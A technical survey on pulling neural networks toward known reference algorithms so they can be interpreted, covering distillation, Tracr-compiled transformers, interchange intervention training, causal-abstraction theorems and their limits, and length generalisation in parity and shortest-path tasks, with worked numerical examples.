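# Training neural networks to follow a known algorithm so that they can be understood

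## How a network can be pulled toward a known algorithm

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a score for how wrong the network's outputs are on example inputs. Nobody specifies the steps the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and the weights are unlabelled. Some researchers therefore add a second term to the loss, which penalises differences between the network and a procedure that people already understand, called the reference algorithm. This can be a short program, a decision tree, a signal-processing routine, or a causal model (a set of named variables with a rule for computing each one from the others). If the added term makes the network follow the reference algorithm, people can understand the network by studying the algorithm.

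Unless a network is pulled toward a particular algorithm, training rewards only correct outputs, which many algorithms can produce. Even a function as simple as exclusive-or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, can be computed in many ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 formulas for XOR built from AND, OR and NOT, none more than three levels deep. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 consistent ways to read each one as logic gates. Even with access to every weight, they could not use the field's usual criteria to determine which formula the network was running.

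Separately trained networks also differ from one another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. (A different number of units is weaker than a different algorithm, but it does show that perfect accuracy leaves the inside undetermined.)

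### The two-part loss

The methods fit one general formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

Training minimizes the task loss plus λ times the matching loss. The task loss is the ordinary objective, the matching loss measures the mismatch with the reference algorithm, and the researcher picks the number λ. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) uses this sum with one particular matching loss. When λ = 0, training is ordinary. A small λ mostly affects the choice among networks that do the task about equally well. As λ grows, the same mismatch adds more to the sum, so the minimum shifts toward networks that follow the algorithm closely, even if they are less accurate.

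How much accuracy could be lost depends on the algorithm. If it solves the task exactly and the network is large enough to run it, some setting of the weights brings both the task loss and the matching loss close to zero, and λ affects only which solution training reaches. If the algorithm fits the data only roughly, the two losses conflict, and λ determines how much accuracy is traded for a closer match. Values of λ don't carry over between methods because matching losses come in different units (an angle between vectors in one, a squared distance between weights in another). A large λ doesn't guarantee a close match either, because training can stall, so it helps to know the final matching loss as well as the accuracy.

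The network can be compared with the algorithm by its outputs, its attention patterns or activations (the intermediate values inside the network), its responses when someone overwrites one of those values, or its weights.

### Matching outputs

Output matching comes from knowledge distillation, a technique for compressing a large "teacher" network into a small "student". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it its name and its standard form. A classifier ends in one raw score $z_i$ per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

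$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature T is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, which makes the differences among the teacher's small probabilities for wrong answers visible. For example, the teacher might give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. The student trains on a weighted average of two losses, one against the correct labels and one against these softened probabilities. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it trained on the labels alone and 74 when it also matched a larger network, which made 67. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

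The teacher in those experiments is another network, but the same loss can pull a student toward a known algorithm if the teacher is a decision tree or a program. Hinton and colleagues treat a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights that implement it. That definition suits compression but is too loose for understanding how the student works. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the language model GPT-2 with its distilled version, DistilGPT2, on continuing a number sequence. One first-layer component of GPT-2, which draws on earlier similar items in the sequence, had no counterpart in DistilGPT2, which also combined several of the teacher's functions into single components. Some of these differences were inevitable because DistilGPT2 has six layers and GPT-2 has twelve, but a loss based only on outputs does nothing to discourage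 them. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a term that aligns internal components of the student and teacher, and reports that this produces better students than matching outputs alone.

### The parts of a transformer

To make a network match more than an algorithm's outputs, a researcher has to state the algorithm in terms of the network's parts. Most work with programs uses the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with feed-forward layers, or MLPs, which transform the vector at each position separately.

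An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. With the vectors stacked into a matrix $x$, one row per position, a head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{\top}), \qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_{OV}$$

Each row of the attention pattern $A$ lists how much one position draws from every position, as shares that add up to 1. $W_{QK}$ determines which positions it draws from, and $W_{OV}$ what it takes from them.

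Each layer adds its result to the vectors it receives and leaves the rest of their contents in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream and centred their description on it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It works as a shared memory in which early layers write results that later layers read.

### From a program to weights: RASP and Tracr

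Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to those parts. Arithmetic at each position stands for a feed-forward layer. An operation named `select` marks which positions draw on which, as an attention pattern does, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, as the head then does. The program that reverses a string takes two lines:

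```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", `indices` is [0, 1, 2] and `length` is [3, 3, 3], so `length - indices - 1` comes to [2, 1, 0]. These are the positions from which each output letter should come. `select` compares them with the actual indices and marks the matches:

$$\text{flip}(\text{hey}) = \begin{bmatrix} F & F & T \\ F & T & F \\ T & F & F \end{bmatrix}$$

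`aggregate` averages the values marked T in each row. Each row here has only one T, so it copies a single letter. The top row belongs to the first output position and its T is in the last column, so the first output is "y". The middle row gives "e" and the bottom row "h", producing "yeh".

RASP computes the length in an earlier attention step. It takes a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, and every position averages that sequence over the whole input. For "hey" the average is 1/3, and its inverse, 3, is the length. Reversal therefore needs two attention layers, one to find the length and one to move the letters, with a feed-forward step in between for the subtraction.

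RASP gives the number of layers and heads but not the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces them. The compiler turns the program into a graph with one node per operation and lists the values each node can take, which is feasible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. It then translates each node into a block of weights. Operations at single positions become feed-forward blocks that act as lookup tables, or as piecewise approximations where the values are numerical. A `select` becomes a $W_{QK}$ matrix and its `aggregate` a $W_{OV}$ matrix. The compiler places the blocks in layers so that each runs after its inputs have been computed, gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and assembles the final matrices. Softmax cannot produce exact zeros, so the compiler multiplies the attention scores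 by a large factor (100 by default), which leaves almost no weight on positions that the `select` did not choose.

One of their compiled models computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds a variable `is_x`, and one holds the answer, so a reader can name the variable that any number in the network belongs to. On the input "xacx", a feed-forward layer writes 1 into `is_x` at both x's. The next attention layer then averages `is_x` over the positions up to the current one and writes the answers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

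Unlike compiled networks, learned networks don't reserve separate dimensions for each variable, and language models compute with probabilities, which RASP cannot express. *ALTA*, a later language and compiler, adds loops, but Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. The compiled model is more useful here as a target, a network with known contents that a trained one can be made to resemble.

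### Pulling on the inside

Weiss and colleagues tried pulling a transformer's attention patterns toward those of a RASP program. The task, double-histogram, was to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. A transformer trained on correct answers alone reached 99.58% accuracy, but its attention patterns did not match the program's. When they added a squared-error loss between the network's patterns and the program's, accuracy was 99.9% and the patterns looked like the program's, though they compared them only by eye, on plots. Attention patterns show only where information moves, so two networks with the same patterns can still compute different things from that information.

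Matching activations constrains the network more tightly, because the loss can directly target the algorithm's intermediate values. Benchmarks built on classical algorithms include such values as training targets, called hints. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, fine-tuned GPT-2-large together with a linear map so that the map turns the model's residual stream into that of a compiled RASP program, layer by layer. Their loss has three terms, each with weight 1: the task loss, a cosine distance between the mapped and compiled vectors, and a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary text.

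Even with a loss on every layer, a network can encode a variable differently from the algorithm it is trained to follow. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting program into a smaller residual stream, using a loss on the outputs and on every layer. They froze the original weights and trained only the projection between the large stream and the small one. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original marked each token's target position by activating one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to have stored it as a single number. Arguably that is the same algorithm with a different encoding, but anyone reading the network with the compiler's labels would misread that variable.

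A network can also be trained to respond to interventions as the known algorithm does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses interchange interventions, which replace one internal value with the value it takes on another input. Training penalises the network when its output after the replacement differs from that of a causal model given the same replacement. The paper's smallest example is a network that computes AND. It has two hidden units, one meant to carry each input, and outputs true when they sum to more than 1. The network gets all four input pairs right. But when it runs on (false, true) with the first unit's value replaced by its value from (true, false), the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. The network therefore outputs false, while the causal model, now holding two true values, outputs true. Six of the 32 possible replacements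 fail in this way, and one training step on the penalty fixes them all.

Lastly, training can start from weights that implement the algorithm and keep them close to those values. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, set a network's initial weights $\Theta_0$ so that it exactly performs a classical texture-analysis routine, then fine-tune it with the penalty $\lambda\lVert\Theta - \Theta_0\rVert^2$, trying λ at 0, 0.1 and 1. They tie the weights to the algorithm because an architecture modelled on an algorithm has the same interpretation whatever its weights are, so that interpretation is of little help in understanding what a particular trained network has learned.

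### Three meanings of "legible"

People can mean different things when they call such a network legible, or interpretable, and they often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the algorithm's variables are decodable, meaning that a simple readout, usually a linear map, recovers their values from the activations. Geiger and colleagues point out that the information a readout finds may have no causal role in the network. In their AND network, the first hidden unit does affect the output. It is at least 0.45 when the first input is true and at most 0.05 when it is false, so any cut-off in between decodes that input without error. The unit still fails the swaps because its exact value also depends slightly on the other input, which matters near the threshold.

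A stronger claim is that the variables cause the output in the way the algorithm specifies. An explanation that meets this standard is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the network actually performs. To test this, researchers can change a variable inside the network and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Vergara-Browne and Soto ran a weaker test. They added noise to the part of the residual stream that holds the program's variables, and performance fell much further than it did with noise in random directions. This shows that the model depends on that part of the stream, but adding noise can't show whether each variable plays its own role from the program.

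The third claim is that a person can use the explanation, for example to predict what the network will do on a new input or to find and fix a fault. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic stance on which this usefulness is what matters, even if several incompatible explanations pass. Usefulness and faithfulness don't imply each other. A program of ten thousand lines could survive every swap test and still be too long for anyone to keep in mind, while a rough decision tree might help people predict a network whose internal computation looks nothing like a tree. Each result therefore needs to be checked against all three meanings, and the check for usefulness has to involve people.

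## What has been proved about matching an algorithm

A network is faithful to an algorithm if changing the network's internal variables has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Researchers can state this claim exactly and prove theorems about it because anyone who has the weights can change any number inside the network. The theorems cover less than they may seem to, because they depend on how the researcher pairs parts of the network with variables of the algorithm, and most of them apply only to the inputs used in training.

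### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. The researcher runs the model on $s$ and records the value of an internal variable $V$, then runs it on $b$, replaces the value of $V$ with the recorded one, and recomputes everything downstream. $\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}, b, s, V)$ denotes the output of a model $\mathcal{M}$ after this intervention. The definition applies to both a causal model $\mathcal{C}$ and a network $\mathcal{N}$, but for the network the researcher must first choose an alignment map $\Pi$, which assigns to $V$ the units $\Pi(V)$ that are meant to carry it.

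Interchange intervention training (IIT), the method of Geiger and colleagues, makes the same swap in both models and penalises any difference between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C}, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of inputs. The units $\Pi(V)$ have no target of their own, so they can encode $V$ in any way, as long as swapping the encoding has the right effect on the output. Because the swapped-in value comes from the run on $s$, the gradient flows back through both runs, and a weight that contributes to both gets two updates.

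To score a network, researchers use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two models give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C}, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $\kappa$ turns the network's raw scores into an answer (usually by picking the highest), and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the accuracy is 1, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment map.

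The main theorem is that if the IIT loss is zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. This assumes that the loss on a single swap is never negative, and is zero only when the network's answer agrees with the causal model's. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so a total loss of zero means the answers agree on every swap. The converse is false, since the answers can agree on every swap while the loss is well above zero.

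### The AND network, worked through

Geiger and colleagues' two-unit AND network shows how the converse fails, and its weights explain where the six failed swaps come from. With true as 1 and false as 0, its hidden units and output score are

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The network outputs "true" if the score is above zero. On the four possible inputs the scores are 0.05 for (true, true), −0.5 for (true, false), −0.45 for (false, true) and −1 for (false, false), so every output is correct.

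The causal model has two variables, one for each input, aligned with $h_1$ and $h_2$. The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs, and each pair gives one swap per variable, for 32 swaps in total. In 24 of them the causal model outputs "false", and the network does too, by a wide margin. In the other eight, the value in $h_1$ after the swap comes from an input where $x_1$ is true and the value in $h_2$ from one where $x_2$ is true, so the output should be "true". The table gives the network's score for each combination of these values, before and after one training update. Each combination occurs twice, once from swapping $h_1$ and once from swapping $h_2$.

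| | $h_2$ from (true, true) | $h_2$ from (false, true) |
|---|---|---|
| **$h_1$ from (true, true)** | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0 → 0.18 |
| **$h_1$ from (true, false)** | 0 → 0.18 | −0.05 → 0.13 |

Before the update only the top-left cell is above zero. If a score of exactly zero counts as "false", three of the four cells are wrong, which accounts for the six failures and gives an accuracy of 81.25%. (Four of the six land exactly on the threshold, so the figure depends on that convention.)

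The update trains on the worst case, with base (false, true), source (true, false) and a swap of $h_1$. A logistic function turns its score of −0.05 into a probability of 0.4875 for "true". The target is 1, so the error is 0.5125. The published new weights are what one step of gradient descent gives with a learning rate of 0.1. The bias rises by 0.0512, to −0.9488. The weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$ rises by the same amount, to 0.5012, through the run on the source, and the weight from $x_2$ to $h_2$ rises to 0.5512 through the run on the base. The two weights of 0.05 stay put, because the inputs they multiply were 0 in those runs. The output weights become 1.0231 and 1.0256. The same swap now scores

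$$1.0231 \times 0.5012 + 1.0256 \times 0.5512 - 0.9488 \approx 0.13$$

All eight scores that should be positive now are positive, and the other 24 are at −0.28 or below, so the accuracy is 100%. The causal model is already an abstraction of the network, even though the loss on the swap the network trained on has only fallen from about 0.72 to 0.63.

This kind of loss (cross-entropy, which most classifiers use) never meets the theorem's condition, because it reaches zero only if the scores are infinite. A weaker statement is more useful in practice. A swap can fail only if the network gives the right answer a probability of one half or less, which makes the loss on that swap at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The share of swaps that fail is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.693. If the average loss is 0.01, at most about 1.4% of swaps fail.

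Computing the accuracy exactly requires averaging over all pairs of inputs, and a dataset of 10,000 inputs has 100 million pairs, so Geiger and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of pairs. The estimate can be good for inputs like those in the sample, but it proves nothing about other inputs.

Full accuracy also doesn't determine everything inside the network. The condition concerns one variable of the causal model at a time, with the others merged into the rules around it, and the loss doesn't penalise units outside the alignment map for affecting the output (a later variant, strict IIT, does). Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat abstraction by interchange interventions as one of several notions and define a stronger one, which requires each rule of the causal model to correspond to a part of the network. The usual definitions require this only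 of the variables. They leave open how often typical examples meet the stronger definition.

### When the map does the computing

In the AND network, the alignment is fixed before training and refers to individual units. Researchers studying a network someone else trained usually can't do this, because trained networks tend to spread a variable over many units. So they learn an invertible function that converts the activations to new coordinates. They swap one of the new coordinates, convert back, and run the rest of the network. The standard method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the function until the swaps have the effects expected from the algorithm.

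The function itself could then do some of the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The natural algorithm computes $B_1$ (1 if the first pair is equal, otherwise 0) and $B_2$ (the same for the second pair), and answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$. A different circuit for the same task stores $B_1$ in a variable $D_1$, which has no effect on anything else. It computes the whole answer directly from the four objects, stores it in a variable $D_2$, and copies $D_2$ to the output.

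We can describe the circuit's state by two new coordinates, $D_1$ and whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$. The second always equals $B_2$, and the description is invertible, so both variables of the natural algorithm seem to be present. If both pairs are equal, then $D_1 = D_2 = 1$ and the new coordinates are (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate with a 0 from a source whose first pair is unequal gives (0, 1), which converts back to $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 0$. The answer changes from "yes" to "no", as it would in the natural algorithm. But the conversion compared $B_1$ with $B_2$, which the circuit never does, and overwriting $D_1$ directly leaves the output unchanged.

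Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can be done almost everywhere. If the map may be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
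- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, because each activation pattern identifies its input, the map can assign every variable the value it should have for that input. Because every output is produced by some activation pattern, the map back to activations can send the variables' values to a pattern that yields the answer the algorithm requires. These assumptions are mild for language models, so the result is hard to dismiss as a technicality. Without some restriction on the map, finding that a network "implements" an algorithm is no evidence about the network.

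The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn one. On the task with two pairs of objects, where guessing gets about 50%, their most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random, untrained weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match first works out the order of the names and then picks one. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model only began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every checkpoint, including the first.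 With linear maps, this accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

Learning failed for one of the algorithms for the paired-objects task, which stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were too small. More importantly, the swaps mostly failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training sentences.

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on that kind of failure. They accept the theorem and are willing to keep the permissive definition, under which whether a network implements an algorithm depends on the class of maps allowed. But they argue that such a claim can be true without explaining anything. People want an explanation so that they can predict what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces really uses the natural algorithm, the child should also cope when arrows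 replace the faces. A map that encodes the network's own variables has some chance of carrying over to such inputs, while one that amounts to a lookup table has very little. Both sides seem to agree on this, since Sutter, Minder and colleagues also want generalisation to play a central part. This turns a question that looked mathematical into an empirical one, to be settled by testing on held-out inputs.

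Among training methods, IIT with a fixed alignment largely avoids this problem. The map is chosen in advance and only names units, so any rise in accuracy during training must come from changes to the weights. The circuit with the idle $D_1$ would fail at once, because swapping $D_1$ leaves its output unchanged. Methods that learn the map and the network together are more exposed, since a better map can lower the matching loss without changing the network. Tracr-Injection is one of these methods, although its map is linear and the 2025 theorem requires non-linear maps.

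### Linear maps can mislead too

Keeping the map linear doesn't fully protect against false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that handles verb number correctly and has one extra unit. The unit records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), and it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the rest of the model. A linear map can still make gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

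To see how, let $g$ be the idle unit and $n$ a direction in the activations that sets verb number, plural above zero and singular below. Take two sentences with singular subjects, a masculine base with $(g, n) = (-1, -0.5)$ and a feminine source with $(1, -0.5)$. Rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that the new ones are $u = (g+n)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (n-g)/\sqrt{2}$. Swap $u$ and keep $v$. Converting back gives

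$$n' = \frac{u_{\text{source}} + v_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{(1 - 0.5) + (-0.5 + 1)}{2} = 0.5$$

The verb becomes plural. Half of the difference in $g$ has spilled over into $n$, although nothing in the model connects the two.

They call the result a parasite feature and prove that an invertible linear map can build one whenever three conditions hold. First, some direction must separate the inputs by the feature. Second, some direction must steer the output. Third, the groups of activations must each be compact enough, and far enough apart, that a single linear stretch can move one group across the steering threshold without disturbing the other. The two directions can be perpendicular and concern unrelated things. A similar theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

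This can also happen with variables that researchers find plausible. One of the two main cases is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which other researchers had already proposed as a variable. The sum of 27 and 64 is 91, with a carry. If someone replaces the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which has none, the answer should drop to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations could not reliably find a variable that behaves this way. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates did find one, and its swaps worked well, but further tests suggest that the model doesn't use it. Within those two coordinates, the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer. When the researchers deleted both coordinates, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they deleted two random ones. Networks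 can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof. For subject-verb agreement, which the language model they tested does perform, the two directions lined up.

Deleting the supposed variable is therefore an easy extra check for any method that learns a linear map. Vergara-Browne and Soto's noise test on Tracr-Injection works on the same principle, and its result is evidence against a purely parasitic match.

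### Rules that the training data never use

Even if the alignment is undisputed and the network matches the algorithm perfectly on every training input, it may differ from the algorithm on other inputs, because the training inputs may not exercise every part of the algorithm. The compiler *ALTA* makes it possible to list the parts they miss.

An ALTA program has named variables at each position, attention heads that copy values between positions, and a set of rules that update the variables. Take parity, the task of reporting whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. One program works from left to right. Each position starts with its own digit as its parity, and only the first is marked as done. In every layer, a position whose left neighbour is done combines the neighbour's parity with its own and becomes done too. On the input 1, 0, 1, the second position becomes 1 in the first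 layer, and the third becomes 0 in the second layer, which is correct because the string has two 1s. One of the program's seven rules reads:

```
if  done = 0  and  done_left = 1  and  parity_left = 1  and  parity = 0
then  parity becomes 1
```

The compiler gives each rule one hidden unit in the feed-forward layer. The unit for this rule has a weight of 1 from each of the four required values and a bias of −3, so its input is 1 when all four conditions hold and 0 or less otherwise. Its outgoing weights subtract 1 from the dimension for "parity = 0" and add 1 to the dimension for "parity = 1".

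In trace supervision, the researchers run the program on every training input, record all variables before and after each layer, and train the feed-forward layer to turn each "before" vector into the matching "after" vector. They take the attention weights and everything else from the compiler. This is about as much help as a network could get, so anything the network still fails to learn is probably missing from the data.

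They call a set of rules minimal for a training set if nobody can remove a rule, or a single condition from a rule, without changing the program's result on some training example. Two theorems connect this to the loss, which here is the error in reproducing the recorded vectors plus a penalty, α times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases:

1. If the rules are not minimal for the training data, the compiled weights are not a strict coordinate-wise local minimum of the loss.
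2. If the rules are minimal and α is below 1, they are.

"Coordinate-wise" means changing one weight at a time. In the first theorem, the outgoing weights of a rule that never fires in training affect no training output, so only the penalty acts on them, pulling them towards zero. The same is true of the weight that encodes an unnecessary condition. The proof of the second theorem checks every weight in turn. Moving a weight that is zero can only increase the penalty. Moving any other weight by a small amount ε either raises the penalty or adds at least ε to the reproduction error and lowers the penalty by at most αε, so with α below 1 the loss goes up in both directions.

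The second theorem doesn't rule out a lower loss from changing two weights together, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the compiled weights. It also covers only the feed-forward layers of programs whose variables take a fixed set of values. The first theorem is more useful in practice, as a warning that the data leave some weights undetermined even when every intermediate value is supplied. Researchers can use the program to identify those weights before training a network.

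### Three programs for parity

The researchers tested this on three parity programs, each correct at every length for which someone compiles it. The training strings had up to 20 digits and the test strings 21 to 40. For each program they built the minimal version by deleting every rule that never fires in training and resetting the entries for unseen positions and symbols to default values. (They assumed that the remaining rules had no superfluous conditions, so this is a little short of the formal definition.)

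| Program | How it works | What strings of up to 20 digits leave out | Minimal version on 21–40 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, absolute positions | Passes the parity along, finding the left neighbour by its position number | Entries for positions beyond those seen | Fails |
| Sum and modulo | Counts the 1s in one attention step, then looks up whether the count is odd | Rules for counts above 20 | Works only if the string has no more 1s than in training |
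| Sequential, relative positions | Passes the parity along, always reading "one place to the left" | Nothing | Works |

The original compiled models got everything right. Networks trained with trace supervision instead behaved like the minimal versions and failed where those failed. Only the program with relative positions generalised to all the test strings. Small network size is unlikely to explain the failures, since the models for the two failing programs used feed-forward networks with four hidden layers of 4,096 units.

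This result is discouraging for legibility, because the explanation "it counts the 1s and checks whether the count is odd" is correct only up to the largest count in training. Someone who knew that the network had learned from the sum-and-modulo program, and had matched it perfectly on all the training data, would expect the network to handle a string with 25 ones. The network would fail, because training had not taught it what to do with a count of 25.

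The team also trained transformers on inputs and answers alone, varying the number of layers, the type of position encoding, and whether layers shared weights. All of them behaved like the minimal sum-and-modulo program, working on somewhat longer strings but not on strings with more 1s than those in training. In principle, a transformer with shared weights and at least 20 layers could have learned the relative program, which has seven rules, compared with 31 for the minimal sum-and-modulo program. Training seems to have favoured the program that needs the fewest layers rather than the one with the fewest rules.

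Two further tasks show that the data are often sufficient if the network also gets the right intermediate values. The minimal version of an ALTA program for addition, built from sums of numbers with at most three digits, adds numbers of any length. For SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the minimal program solves all of the hardest test splits. Transformers trained on SCAN's commands and action sequences alone generalised poorly, even with 256 layers each in the encoder and decoder, so ordinary training didn't find the program that the examples determine.

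### How many examples, and how far they reach

ALTA's theorems concern which examples a network needs, and not how many. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, address the number for C-RASP, a variant of RASP built around counting. They assume that a small transformer, the teacher, implements a C-RASP program, and that a larger one, the student, learns by "guess and check". This means drawing random weights, from a finite set of $Q$ allowed values, until a draw makes no training errors. A student with $L$ layers and width $d$ then has an error rate below ε, with high probability, after a number of examples of order

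$$\frac{L\,d\,\log Q}{\varepsilon}$$

The argument counts how many of the student's weights have to take particular values for the teacher to fit inside it. The fewer such weights there are, the more likely a random draw is to contain the teacher. Counting all the student's weights would give a bound that grows with $d^2$, so having a small program does help. In the paper's example, a program that recognises balanced parentheses, the full formula still requires more than 180 million strings for a student with seven layers, a width of 512 and 256 allowed weight values, and a target error rate of 1%.

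The bound is also of limited use for understanding the network, because it concerns only outputs. The student it describes need not contain the program, even though the proof counts students that do. The guarantee holds only for the distribution the examples come from, which has a maximum length, so it wouldn't cover the longer strings on which two of the parity programs failed.

A theorem on shortest paths does go beyond the training distribution, and it also reaches the inside of the network. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, study the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the distance from a starting point to every node of a network of roads or links. Each node repeatedly updates its distance from its neighbours' distances and the lengths of the links to them:

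$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,\big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)$$

The minimum includes the node itself, with a link length of 0. If the start connects to A by a link of length 3, and A connects to B by a link of length 4, then A gets its distance of 3 in the first round and B gets its distance of 7 in the second.

They train a graph neural network, in which each node updates a vector using those of its neighbours, and they build the minimum into its architecture. In the simplest version the network has only five parameters:

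$$h_v = \sigma\Big(w_2 \min_{u}\, \sigma\big(W_{11}\,x_u + W_{12}\,w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

Here $x_u$ is the current distance of node $u$, and σ replaces negative numbers with 0. This network performs one Bellman–Ford round if $w_2W_{11} = w_2W_{12} = 1$ and $w_2b_1 + b_2 = 0$. Low error on eight graphs of one or two links each provably forces these equations to hold approximately. If the error at every node of those eight graphs is below ε/20, the error on any graph of any size is at most ε times the correct value, plus ε.

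The main theorem covers networks with many layers and $K$ rounds of the algorithm. The loss is the average error on the final distances plus a penalty η for every non-zero parameter, and the training set has to include a particular family of small graphs. The proof is a counting argument. With $L$ layers, each containing small networks of $m$ layers, $mL + mK + K$ non-zero parameters are enough to run Bellman–Ford exactly, and the small graphs are chosen so that no network with fewer can fit them. Each extra parameter would add η to the loss, so any network whose loss is within ε of the minimum, with ε below η, must have exactly that many. A network with so few parameters reduces to $K$ rounds of "multiply, add, take the minimum", and the remaining graphs constrain the multipliers. If the training graphs have $M$ reachable nodes in total, the relative error of the computed distances on any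 graph is then at most $M\varepsilon$. For example, two rounds, two layers and $m = 2$ require ten non-zero parameters. With 50 reachable nodes in the training set, η has to be below 0.001, and the error on a graph of any size stays below 5%.

In this theorem, the architecture and the penalty on non-zero parameters make the inside of the network match Bellman–Ford, although the loss never compares the two. This is possible because the algorithm has so few parts. A network that has learned to add a link's length to a distance on a graph with two links uses the same parameters on a graph with a million. Likewise, short strings use all seven rules of the parity program with relative positions. The sum-and-modulo program needs a separate rule for every count, so training on small counts cannot supply the rules for large ones.

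Nerem and colleagues' guarantee applies only once training has reached a loss close to the minimum. Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, so in their experiments they penalise the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead. They report that gradient descent then finds networks that extrapolate. The proof also relies on an architecture that already takes minimums over neighbours, so the researchers had to know a good deal about the algorithm before training started.

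## Experiments that train responses to swapped activations

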